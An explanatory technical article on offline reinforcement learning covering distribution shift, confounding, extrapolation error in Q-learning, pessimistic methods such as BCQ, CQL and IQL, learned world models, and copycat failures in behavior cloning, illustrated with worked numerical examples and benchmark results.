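# Distribution shift and spurious temporal correlations in offline reinforcement learning and learned world models

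## What changes when a policy learned from a fixed log takes control

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. In the usual online form, it acts, receives the result and adjusts, over many trials. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn only from a fixed set of recorded interactions, such as hospital treatment histories or hours of human driving. This avoids trial and error on patients or in traffic, which is costly and dangerous. But learning this way is hard because the records show what happened while somebody else was choosing the actions.

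### States, actions and the log

In one example, a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a marked target. The state describes where the gripper and block are and how fast the block is moving at one moment. An action is the next push, with a direction and a force. The arm receives a reward after each action, say 1 if the block is on the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

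The standard mathematical framework for such a task is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state, a distribution d₀ of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the block got where it is. If the camera misses something that matters, such as the block's weight, the process is partially observed, and the policy has to use the history of observations and actions.

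Now let a person steer the arm with a joystick for a few thousand episodes while a computer stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The person's way of steering is the behavior policy, and the stored steps are the offline dataset, or log. The probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory is a product:

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

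A new policy changes only the π factors, but each state depends through T on the previous state and action, so a change in the first push affects everything after it. Suppose the operator's first push sends the block through the middle of the table in nine episodes out of ten and along the back wall in one out of ten. A learned policy that reverses these proportions will send the block along the wall in nine episodes out of ten. The state-action distribution has changed even though T is the same. This distribution is how often each state comes up under the policy, multiplied by how often the policy takes each action there.

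Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theorem that goes back to work by Ross and colleagues in 2011. The learner gets a log in which every state is labeled with the correct action, and the trained policy errs on a fraction ε of states like those in the log. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead run its own policy and receive correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. With ε at 1 percent and 100 steps, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is one, ignoring constants. The first guarantees nothing, because the episode has only 100 steps. The bounds differ because a single bad push can put the block somewhere the operator never let it go, where the 1 percent error rate does not hold and the errors may continue to the end of the episode.

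### New states, new actions, new dynamics

The block at the back wall is an example of a new state. In the value-based methods that Levine and colleagues analyze, new states cause problems only when the policy is in use, because training evaluates only states from the log. A policy can therefore show no sign of the problem during training and still fail on the table.

New actions in familiar states cause errors earlier, during training. These methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever the new policy would do next. If the operator never took that next action, its value is a guess, and training pushes the policy toward the actions with the highest guesses. Researchers call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. An offline learner can't discover the mistake by trying the overrated action, as an online learner would.

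A change in dynamics is a different kind of shift. If someone waxes the table, the same push from the same state sends the block further. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as an inequality between the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) before and after. Obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule do not change the dynamics, but replacing that rule with one that moves them two cells does.

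Wibowo and colleagues criticize the literature for using "distributional shift" inconsistently, and they reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the dynamics or the reward. By their definition, the gap between a log and a learned policy is a consequence of learning, not a shift. Levine and colleagues use the term more widely, for any difference between the states and actions met in training and those met in use. The wider sense suits offline learning better because the gap between log and policy does harm too, but the distinction behind the narrower sense is worth keeping. Waxing the table after the log is recorded makes the log wrong about the table, whereas changing only the policy leaves the log correct but with little data on the states and actions that now matter.

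The distribution of states and actions can shift considerably even when the environment stays the same. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compares a log of random actions in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the state-action pairs that come up once a trained agent starts to act, and the two distributions differ clearly. This is partly because the agent has improved on the behavior in the log. An agent trained only on random actions can learn to run, and running takes the robot through states that random actions rarely reach. Logs from a single policy are especially prone to this shift because they cover a narrow range that the agent easily leaves.

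### Support and coverage

The support of a log is the set of state-action pairs it contains. Coverage is how densely the log fills the region that a new policy needs. Both concern pairs, so a log can contain a state and an action without containing the two together. For example, a log might record 10,000 pushes of a block, half in the open and half against a wall. The operator pushed hard 3,000 times, always in the open, and gently the other 7,000 times. The log includes both positions and both forces, but no hard push at the wall. A neural network that takes a position and a force as inputs will still output a prediction for that pair, and the output won't indicate that it is a guess.

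Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that, for a class of processes with linear structure, it is enough for the log to cover the path the best policy would take. If the log covers that path well, their algorithm's shortfall against the best policy is at most proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the bound. This guarantee holds even if the log covers bad paths poorly. However, nobody knows beforehand which path the best policy would take.

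### Watching an action and setting it

Even when a state-action pair appears thousands of times in the log, its outcomes there can be a poor guide to what happens when a policy chooses the action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give an example from sport. A player close to the goal shoots only when healthy, and scores only when healthy and facing an unfit goalkeeper. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who cannot observe the player's health sees half of the shots go in, because the player is always healthy when shooting and only the goalkeeper's health varies. If the coach then orders a shot regardless of the player's health, the chance of scoring is 1/2 times 1/2, or 1/4.

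In Judea Pearl's notation, the coach's records give P(score | shot), but predicting the effect of the order requires P(score | do(shot)). The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets the action from outside. The player's health is an unrecorded confounder, meaning that it affects both the action and the outcome.

The block task can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half the blocks are heavy and half are light, but all look alike on camera. A gentle push moves a light block 10 cm and a heavy one 4 cm, while a hard push moves a light block 30 cm and a heavy one 10 cm. The operator feels the weight through the joystick and pushes heavy blocks hard and light blocks gently. Every push in the log therefore moves its block 10 cm, and a model fitted to the log will predict that force makes no difference. If force is instead set without regard to weight, hard pushes average 20 cm and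 gentle ones 7 cm. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that selecting the records with a given action also changes the distribution of the hidden cause among them. Intervening to set the action does not change that distribution.

More records of the same kind would not help, because the log would be identical in a world where all blocks weigh the same and slide 10 cm at any force. In that world, a hard push set from outside moves the block 10 cm. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general limit that different confounded environments can produce the same observed transitions but respond differently to interventions. A new policy intervenes, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that any calculation of its value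 must use the transition probabilities under intervention.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives three conditions under which the two probabilities agree. Consistency requires that a push have the same result whether the operator chose it or a planner set it. Conditional exchangeability requires that, once the recorded history is known, the operator's choice carry no further information about what each possible push would do. Positivity requires that the operator had some chance of choosing the push in that situation.

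A hidden weight does not by itself break these conditions. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of robotic manipulation, proves that the observed and interventional transitions coincide, for actions within the support, if the recorded history contains everything the behavior policy used. If the operator had been unable to feel the weight, a hard push would not have been evidence of it, and the log would have given the correct averages of 20 cm and 7 cm. Confounding arises when the operator acts on something the log leaves out. An online learner is therefore safe from it, as Schulte and Poupart argue, because the learner's own inputs cause its actions. A program that learns from recorded games of Go is also safe, because both players can see the whole board. Yang and colleagues add that the equality is no use without support, because an operator who always does the same thing in a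 given situation leaves no evidence about the alternatives.

### Two meanings of "spurious correlation"

Offline learning papers use this phrase for two faults with different cures.

Jin and colleagues use "spurious correlation" to mean a pattern that arose by luck. Their simplest case has no states, just a set of actions with noisy rewards. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 recorded tries, another has a true average of 0 and a single try, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The worse action has the higher average in the log about 31 percent of the time. With nine more actions like the worse one, the chance that at least one beats the good action is about 97 percent. A learner that picks the highest average therefore tends to choose the actions with the fewest tries. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as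 a correlation between uncertainty and decision-making. More data removes it if the new data include the neglected actions. With 100 tries each, a bad action beats the good one in about one of every 5,000 logs. Pessimism, which means lowering each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, removes much of the problem without new data.

A policy can also fail because it relies on a correlation that its own behavior creates. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, demonstrated this in a maze where an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same color at the far end. The signal appears only once, but a trained agent doesn't need to remember it, because it takes one route after green and another after purple, so its location reveals the color from the second step on. A policy that stops using the signal after the first step and relies on location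 performs perfectly until something pushes the agent onto the other route. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze to push agents off their usual routes, the agents could no longer pick the correct goal. The ice changes the dynamics, but only to force the agent onto paths that were already possible. *Breaking Habits* (2025) accordingly treats such failures as a problem of unfamiliar trajectories within one environment, separate from adapting to new rewards, observations or dynamics.

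These agents learned online, from their own repetitive experience. A log of one agent's episodes would be just as repetitive, and a million more episodes would pair location with signal as consistently as the first thousand. Suau and colleagues call the policy itself the confounder here. Unlike the weight of the heavy blocks, the signal is in the recorded history. This matters for repair because a learner that kept the signal would choose correctly on either route, whereas no learner can recover the unrecorded weight from the log.

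### World models and the planning loop

A program can also learn how the table behaves first and then decide on its pushes. A world model is a learned model that takes a state or observation and an action, and predicts what happens next. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. They define the modern version as the probability of the next state, observation and reward given the current state and action. The term is also used more loosely to include video generators that take no action as input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that these generators average over the behavior in their data, which limits their use for control.

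With an action-conditioned model, the arm can plan. At each step the controller generates many candidate sequences of pushes, perhaps 500 sequences of ten pushes each. For each sequence, the model predicts the state after the first push, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The controller scores every rollout, for instance by the predicted distance between block and target, and the arm executes only the first push of the best sequence. Then the camera takes a new picture and the process repeats. Engineers call this model predictive control. Alternatively, a policy can train on rollouts instead of real episodes and then act without planning. Both methods are forms of model-based control.

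The planner chooses its own pushes, so the model must predict the effects of interventions. The planner can also propose pushes the operator never made. Because it picks the best of 500 scores, it favors sequences the model overrates, much as the learner in Jin and colleagues' example favored the luckiest action. This is called model exploitation. Small errors also multiply along a rollout. If the model gives each step of a 100-step trajectory a probability 5 percent too high, the whole trajectory is about 130 times more likely in the model than on the real table. Replanning helps with errors that show up in the next picture, but it does little if the model ranks the same wrong push first every time.

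### Why consecutive steps depend on one another

Most machine learning methods assume that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The steps of a trajectory are not independent, because each state results from the previous state and action. A block at the wall in one frame is almost certainly at or near the wall in the next. Neighboring states can be very strongly correlated even in a Markov process, where the past adds no information about the future once the present state is known.

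Some quantities, such as the block's weight or the lighting, never vary within an episode. A log of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each has 100,000 rows but only 1,000 independent draws of the weight. Other quantities change together because of the operator's habits. If the arm always reaches the wall at about the fortieth step, after a run of pushes to the right, then the step number, the last few actions and the block's position all predict what comes next about equally well. Training on the log then does little to make a model rely on the position rather than the other two.

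## Value estimates for actions the data rarely or never show

The block log contains no hard push at the wall, but most offline methods still estimate the value of that push and use the estimate to compute the values of recorded pushes. An error in the estimate for one missing action can therefore make the estimates for well-recorded actions inaccurate.

### The Q-learning target

The value Q(s, a) is the return the arm can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. That return consists of the immediate reward r plus the return from the next state s′, scaled down by the discount factor γ. Acting as well as possible in s′ means taking the action with the highest value there, so

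Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ and the average over the next states that can follow. Q-learning turns this equation into a regression problem. For each recorded step, the program computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) from its current estimates and adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves toward it. One such update is a backup. The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but the program finds a′ by comparing its own estimates for every possible action, including those the operator never tried in s′.

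Suppose a gentle push moves the block up to the wall, where the log contains thousands of further gentle pushes. A gentle push from there is worth 5, and the network estimates this accurately. A hard push there would knock the block off the table and is worth 0, but the network saw hard pushes only in the open, where they went well, and it outputs 7. The maximum over actions is then 7 instead of 5. With γ at 0.99 and no reward along the way, the target for the push that led to the wall is 6.93 instead of 4.95, and the target one step earlier is 6.86 instead of 4.90. Both wrong targets are for state-action pairs that the log covers well, so the network fits them closely and the training error can be low even though the estimates are wrong.

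The largest of several value estimates can be too high even when the estimates are correct on average, because taking the maximum tends to select estimates with positive errors. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest estimate is 1.54 on average.

If every backup adds an error of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total error is 0.1 after one backup, 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199 after two, and about 6.3 after 100. In general, a repeated error of ε adds up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), which here is 10. That is a tenth of the largest possible return, which is 100 if no reward exceeds 1.

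That limit assumes the fresh error stays the same size. In a neural network that error may grow, because raising the value of a recorded action also tends to raise the values of similar untested ones. If the network always rates some untested action 5 percent above the best recorded one, each backup multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and they grow without limit.

### Experiments that exposed the error

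*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error and named two causes besides missing data. First, the log may contain too few outcomes of an action to estimate how often each next state follows. Second, training weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the log, so the network fits best on the pairs the operator visited often, even if the new policy visits others. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* calls the problem bootstrapping error because the program builds one estimate on another.

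Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to maximize the output of a value network, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, one agent learned only from data that another agent had produced. In the first, the data came from a DDPG agent that trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, which produced a large and varied dataset. In the second, two agents trained side by side on the same growing dataset, but only one of them controlled the robot. In the third, the data came from a million steps by a trained expert.

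The agent without control did much worse than the one that produced the data in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the expert experiment, it soon moved to actions the expert never took, because it estimated higher values for them. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative, because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. The agent in control tried the actions it overrated, so their poor results entered the data. The other agent overrated different actions that were never tried, so the data had no results to correct those estimates.

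The damage can be large on D4RL, a standard set of offline logs scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports results for soft actor-critic (SAC), a successful online algorithm, trained offline without modification. On expert data from Hopper, SAC scored 0.7, while behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 109.0. On the running robot HalfCheetah, SAC scored 30.5 with random data and −1.9 with expert data. SAC probably did worse with expert data because that data covers a narrower range of actions, so the network had to guess the values of more actions.

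### Where the highest estimates lie

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured how far the highest-valued actions lie from the recorded ones. It trained value networks on D4RL logs, using only the recorded next action in each target, and then trained a policy to maximize those values. The table gives the average action size as a percentage of the largest action the robot can execute. The Pen task uses a robotic hand, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot walks through a maze.

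| Actions | Hopper (medium log) | Pen (cloned log) | AntMaze, U-shaped maze | AntMaze, ultra maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the log | 62% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Value-maximizing | 95% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Value-maximizing, with layer normalization | 94% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The actions with the highest estimated values lie almost at the robot's physical limits, because networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, behave almost linearly outside their training data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising up to the largest force the robot can apply. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, limits how high the estimates can go but hardly changed which actions had the highest estimates. Full force is sometimes the right choice, so the size of these actions doesn't prove that they are bad. But the training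 targets here weren't computed by taking a maximum over actions, so the estimates were already highest for extreme actions before any error had passed from one target to the next.

### BCQ: choosing among recorded actions

The most direct repair is to limit the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning uses the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over only those a′ for which the log contains (s′, a′).

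In the block example, the rule excludes the hard push at the wall, so the maximum is 5. If every action has a single possible outcome and the log consists of whole trajectories, this rule provably finds the best policy that stays within the log. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, and it can do better by joining the start of one trajectory to the end of another. If outcomes are random, one recorded transition does not show all of an action's possible outcomes, and the guarantee does not apply.

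With continuous forces, the robot almost never meets exactly the same state and action twice, so the neural version, BCQ, cannot require an exact match with the log. Instead, it trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. BCQ draws several candidates from this model, uses a second network to adjust each one within a small range, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. One candidate and no adjustment gives behavioral cloning, while many candidates and a wide range give ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages moves toward unfamiliar states.

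BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in all three earlier experiments. In a fourth, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise, and BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert after learning from 100,000 steps. However, staying close to one policy's actions prevents severe failures at the expense of leaving little room for improvement. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods failed to outperform the behavior policy when a single policy had produced the data.

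### CQL: lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, allows every action but changes what the network learns about them. Its usual version minimizes

α · average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded a) ] + ½ · average squared distance from the target,

where the sum covers all actions. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth stand-in for the largest value in the state, so minimizing the first part lowers whichever actions have the highest estimates and raises the recorded ones. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, and α sets the balance.

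At the wall, the estimated value is 5 for the recorded gentle push and 7 for the untested hard push. The bracketed term is then 2.13, and its gradient lowers the hard push's estimate and raises the gentle push's, each with a strength of 0.88. Once the hard push's estimate has fallen to 3, the strength is only 0.12. Recorded rewards keep the gentle push's estimate near its true value, but nothing in the log raises the hard push's estimate again.

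Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. The proof assumes that the behavior policy gives every action some probability in each recorded state, which fits rare actions better than missing ones. The proof for the full learning algorithm also assumes that the policy changes slowly.

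CQL's advantage was largest on mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert data from the Hopper task, CQL scored 110.5. Behavior cloning scored 10.1 because it imitates the random actions as well as the expert ones. On data from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods.

### IQL: never asking about unseen actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the untested estimate altogether. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second network V(s) to approximate the value of the best recorded action in each state. It does this by minimizing

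average of |τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, an action better than V counts nine times as much as an equally distant worse one. If the log contains two actions equally often, worth 0 and 10, V is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over the actions in the support. Statisticians call this quantity an expectile.

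The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), which contains no a′. Kostrikov and colleagues use a separate network for V because an expectile taken directly over the recorded outcomes would overvalue actions that sometimes get lucky. If a push lands the block on the target one time in ten and on the floor nine times, for example, that expectile would give too much weight to the one success. IQL therefore fits Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes, and applies the expectile only to differences between actions. This averaging can't correct for luck if the log contains only one try of the push.

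Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β controls how strongly the policy favors better-than-usual actions. This step doesn't require values for unseen actions either.

AntMaze tests whether a method can combine pieces of poor trajectories, because the logs for its larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes. IQL's scores on six mazes totaled 378.0, compared with 303.6 for CQL, 100.2 for cloning, and 112.2 for Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return. On nine locomotion logs, where good trajectories are common, CQL totaled 698.5 and IQL 692.4. Kostrikov and colleagues set IQL's expectile τ to 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile cut IQL's total return by 16.2 percent, and that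 omitting reward normalization cut it by 17.2 percent. Researchers can tune such settings in a simulator, but a hospital that has only its treatment records can't.

More recent methods keep the same ideas. PARS, introduced with the 2025 measurements, builds on TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to the policy's objective. PARS combines larger rewards with layer normalization, so the network separates recorded actions from distant ones more sharply. It also trains the network to output the lowest possible value for actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the robot's limits, so that the estimates slope downward outside the data. It matched or exceeded the best earlier D4RL results, including in AntMaze Ultra, the largest maze. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) improved TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL on D4RL by shifting the next action in each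 target toward nearby actions with high value and low uncertainty.

### Actions that look good by luck

A log can also mislead about actions it contains, if it contains them only once or twice. Jin and colleagues proved an identity that separates this problem from other sources of loss. Let ι(s, a) be the correct target for a pair, given the learner's estimate of the next state's value, minus the learner's estimate for the pair. An overrated pair has a negative ι. The learned policy's shortfall against the best policy is then the sum of three terms:

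- Spurious correlation is the total of −ι along the path of the learned policy. It is large when that policy goes where the estimates are too high.
- Intrinsic uncertainty is the total of ι along the path of the best policy. It is large when the learner underrates good actions.
- Optimization error is the total estimated advantage of the best policy's actions over the learned policy's. It is zero or negative if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

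With a single decision, the identity is simple algebra. Write μ for the true average reward of an action, m for its average in the log, a* for the best action and â for the chosen one. Then

μ(a*) − μ(â) = [m(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − m(a*)] + [m(a*) − m(â)].

Spurious correlation is the hardest term to control because the same log determines both the errors in the value estimates and the learner's choice of action. Over many possible logs, the errors would average out for an action fixed in advance, but not for one the learner chose because its average in the log was high.

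Suppose a log covers eleven slot-machine arms. Arm A pays 0.6 on average and has 10,000 logged tries. Each of the other ten pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and has one logged try. The chance that at least one of the ten paid out is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent. Any arm that did has a logged average of 1, while arm A's is very close to 0.6, so choosing the highest average picks a worse arm 99.4 percent of the time. If A's logged average is 0.603, the identity gives a loss per pull of 0.6 − 0.003 − 0.397 = 0.2. Nearly all of the harm comes from the first term.

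In longer tasks, the next state can also depend on luck. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a society in which good deeds make a good end more likely but don't guarantee it. In a small sample, some people behave badly and end well, and a robot that learns from them may copy the bad behavior even though the reward for each final state is exact.

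### What pessimism removes

The remedy that Jin and colleagues analyze is to subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) from each estimated target. The penalty has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, it exceeds the error of the estimated target for every state, action and step at once. The estimate is then never above the correct value, and it falls short by at most 2Γ, so ι lies between 0 and 2Γ everywhere. This makes the spurious-correlation term zero or negative. If the learner also takes the highest penalized value, the optimization error is at most zero, and

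shortfall ≤ 2 · expected total of Γ along the best policy's path.

For the eleven arms, Hoeffding's inequality gives a suitable penalty. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, all eleven true averages lie within √(3.04/N) of their recorded averages with probability at least 95 percent, where N is the number of times each arm was tried. The penalty is 0.017 for arm A and 1.74 for each other arm. Subtracting it leaves arm A with a value of about 0.58, while even a lucky arm falls to 1 − 1.74 = −0.74, or 0 after clipping to the possible range, so the pessimistic learner picks A.

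The shortfall bound still contains Γ along the best path, and no offline algorithm can remove that term. Suppose two worlds are identical except that a never-tried push is excellent in one and useless in the other. Both produce the same log, so any algorithm does the same thing in both and must be wrong in one. More generally, Jin and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is some process with linear structure, and some log, for which the expected shortfall is at least a constant multiple of the uncertainty along the best path. Their algorithm matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode.

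The theorem assumes what Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the same probabilities as in the process where the new policy will act. The person collecting the data may choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as this holds. The block log with hidden weights violates compliance because the operator's choice of force reveals the weight. A penalty that shrinks with more tries would then make the learner confident in a wrong answer. The theorem also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed number of steps, and a penalty that bounds the error. In the linear case, the learner must know the features in advance.

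The last condition is the hardest to meet with neural networks. For a table of states and actions, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), but a network has no count N for a push that is missing from the data. Deng and colleagues train several value networks and use their disagreement as the penalty. This disagreement is unreliable early in training, so they add an imitation term that keeps the policy near the data, then gradually reduce it. Zhang and colleagues use only two networks and take half the difference between their values as the penalty. Networks of the same design can agree on a wrong value, especially if they all extend the same upward trend beyond the data. According to the 2025 paper on PARS, a method that relies on ensembles alone may need up to 500 networks. Methods that plan in a learned model can apply similar penalties to the model's predictions, while a Bayesian learner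 averages over the environments that fit the logged data.

### Coverage coefficients

Theorists express the mismatch between a log and a policy as a coverage coefficient. The simplest version divides how often the policy visits each state-action pair by how often the pair appears in the log, then takes the largest ratio. If a policy spends 20 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1 percent of the log, that pair's ratio is 200. If the policy visits a pair that the log lacks, the ratio is infinite.

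In the slot-machine log, arm A makes up 10,000 of 10,010 tries, so the coefficient for always choosing A is 1.001. The coefficient for always choosing one of the other arms is 10,010. Many older guarantees required a modest coefficient for every policy the learner might consider, and this log is far from meeting that requirement. A pessimistic guarantee depends only on the coefficient for the best policy, which here is close to the minimum of 1.

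The visit ratio can exaggerate the difficulty when a value function generalizes well. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer coefficient from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. It compares a candidate value function's average squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the pairs the policy visits with the same average on the pairs in the log. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first average to the second across all candidates. It never exceeds the visit ratio, and it can be much smaller if any function that fits the log must also fit the policy's path. It helps only if the set of candidate functions suits the task, which the log alone can't confirm.

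### When the best action is the rare one

Suppose one of the ten rare arms actually pays 1 with probability 0.9. With only one try, its penalty is still 1.74, so the pessimistic learner chooses A and loses an average of 0.3 per pull. The good arm would need about 31 tries, with 90 percent of them paying out, before its penalized value exceeded A's. The bound is also uninformative here, because 2 × 1.74 is more than the learner can lose on one pull.

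Choosing the highest recorded average is still worse in this case, with an expected reward of 0.51 per pull compared with 0.6 from A. With ties broken at random, this rule picks the good arm only 22 percent of the time, because on average more than three of the nine bad arms also produced a reward. If the good arm were the only alternative to A, the rule's expected reward would be 0.87. Pessimism therefore loses the most reward when the rare actions in a log are mostly good, for instance because an expert occasionally tried something better than the usual routine.

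BCQ, CQL and IQL can have this drawback even when data are plentiful, because they depend on an action's relative frequency. If the best action makes up 1 percent of a million recorded visits to a state, its ten thousand tries are enough to estimate its value well. Yet ten candidates drawn from BCQ's generative model would usually not include it. If its value is 10 and every other action's is 0, IQL's V at τ = 0.9 is only 0.83. CQL's penalty for always taking it is proportional to 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, the same as with a hundred visits and a single try.

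*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert data from HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Performance fell as the random share rose. Having less expert data may explain part of the drop, but a larger random share also makes each expert action rarer and so raises the penalty for choosing it. According to Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed for a safe estimate shrinks as data accumulate, so a fixed α can be far more cautious than necessary on a large dataset.

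## Imitation policies that repeat the previous action

Behavior cloning uses the log to train a network to predict the operator's action from what the operator saw, without estimating values. For this to work, the network's inputs have to contain whatever the operator reacted to. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers often give the policy the last few frames too. The added history usually improves the policy's predictions on recorded driving it wasn't trained on, but sometimes makes it drive worse.

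### Why copying predicts well and drives badly

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for ten steps, then drives for ten steps after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right at 19 of the 20 steps, or 95 percent, and is wrong only when the light changes. A policy that looks at the light but misreads one frame in ten is right only 90 percent of the time, so training that minimizes prediction error favors copying the previous action.

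Once the policy controls the car, the previous action is the policy's own. The car is braking, so the policy keeps braking. It is now wrong at all ten green steps, and the car never starts. The policy that uses the light gets the car moving almost immediately.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. The inputs don't have to include past actions. In driving, for example, two successive frames show whether the car moved. Successive driving actions are also strongly correlated. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, with steering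 and acceleration each on a scale from −1 to 1. They found that the squared change from one step to the next was below 0.001 at 69 percent of steps.

### Experiments with the previous action as an input

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard hidden, the policy has to look at the road. The name causal confusion covers cases like this, where a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it.

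"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests whether seeing the expert's previous action harms imitation on five tasks. These are MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small symbol on the screen. The others saw the original image in the Atari games and random noise in place of the previous action in the other two tasks. All the policies used the same demonstrations and network design, and reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower prediction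 error but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared policies with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with past positions predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

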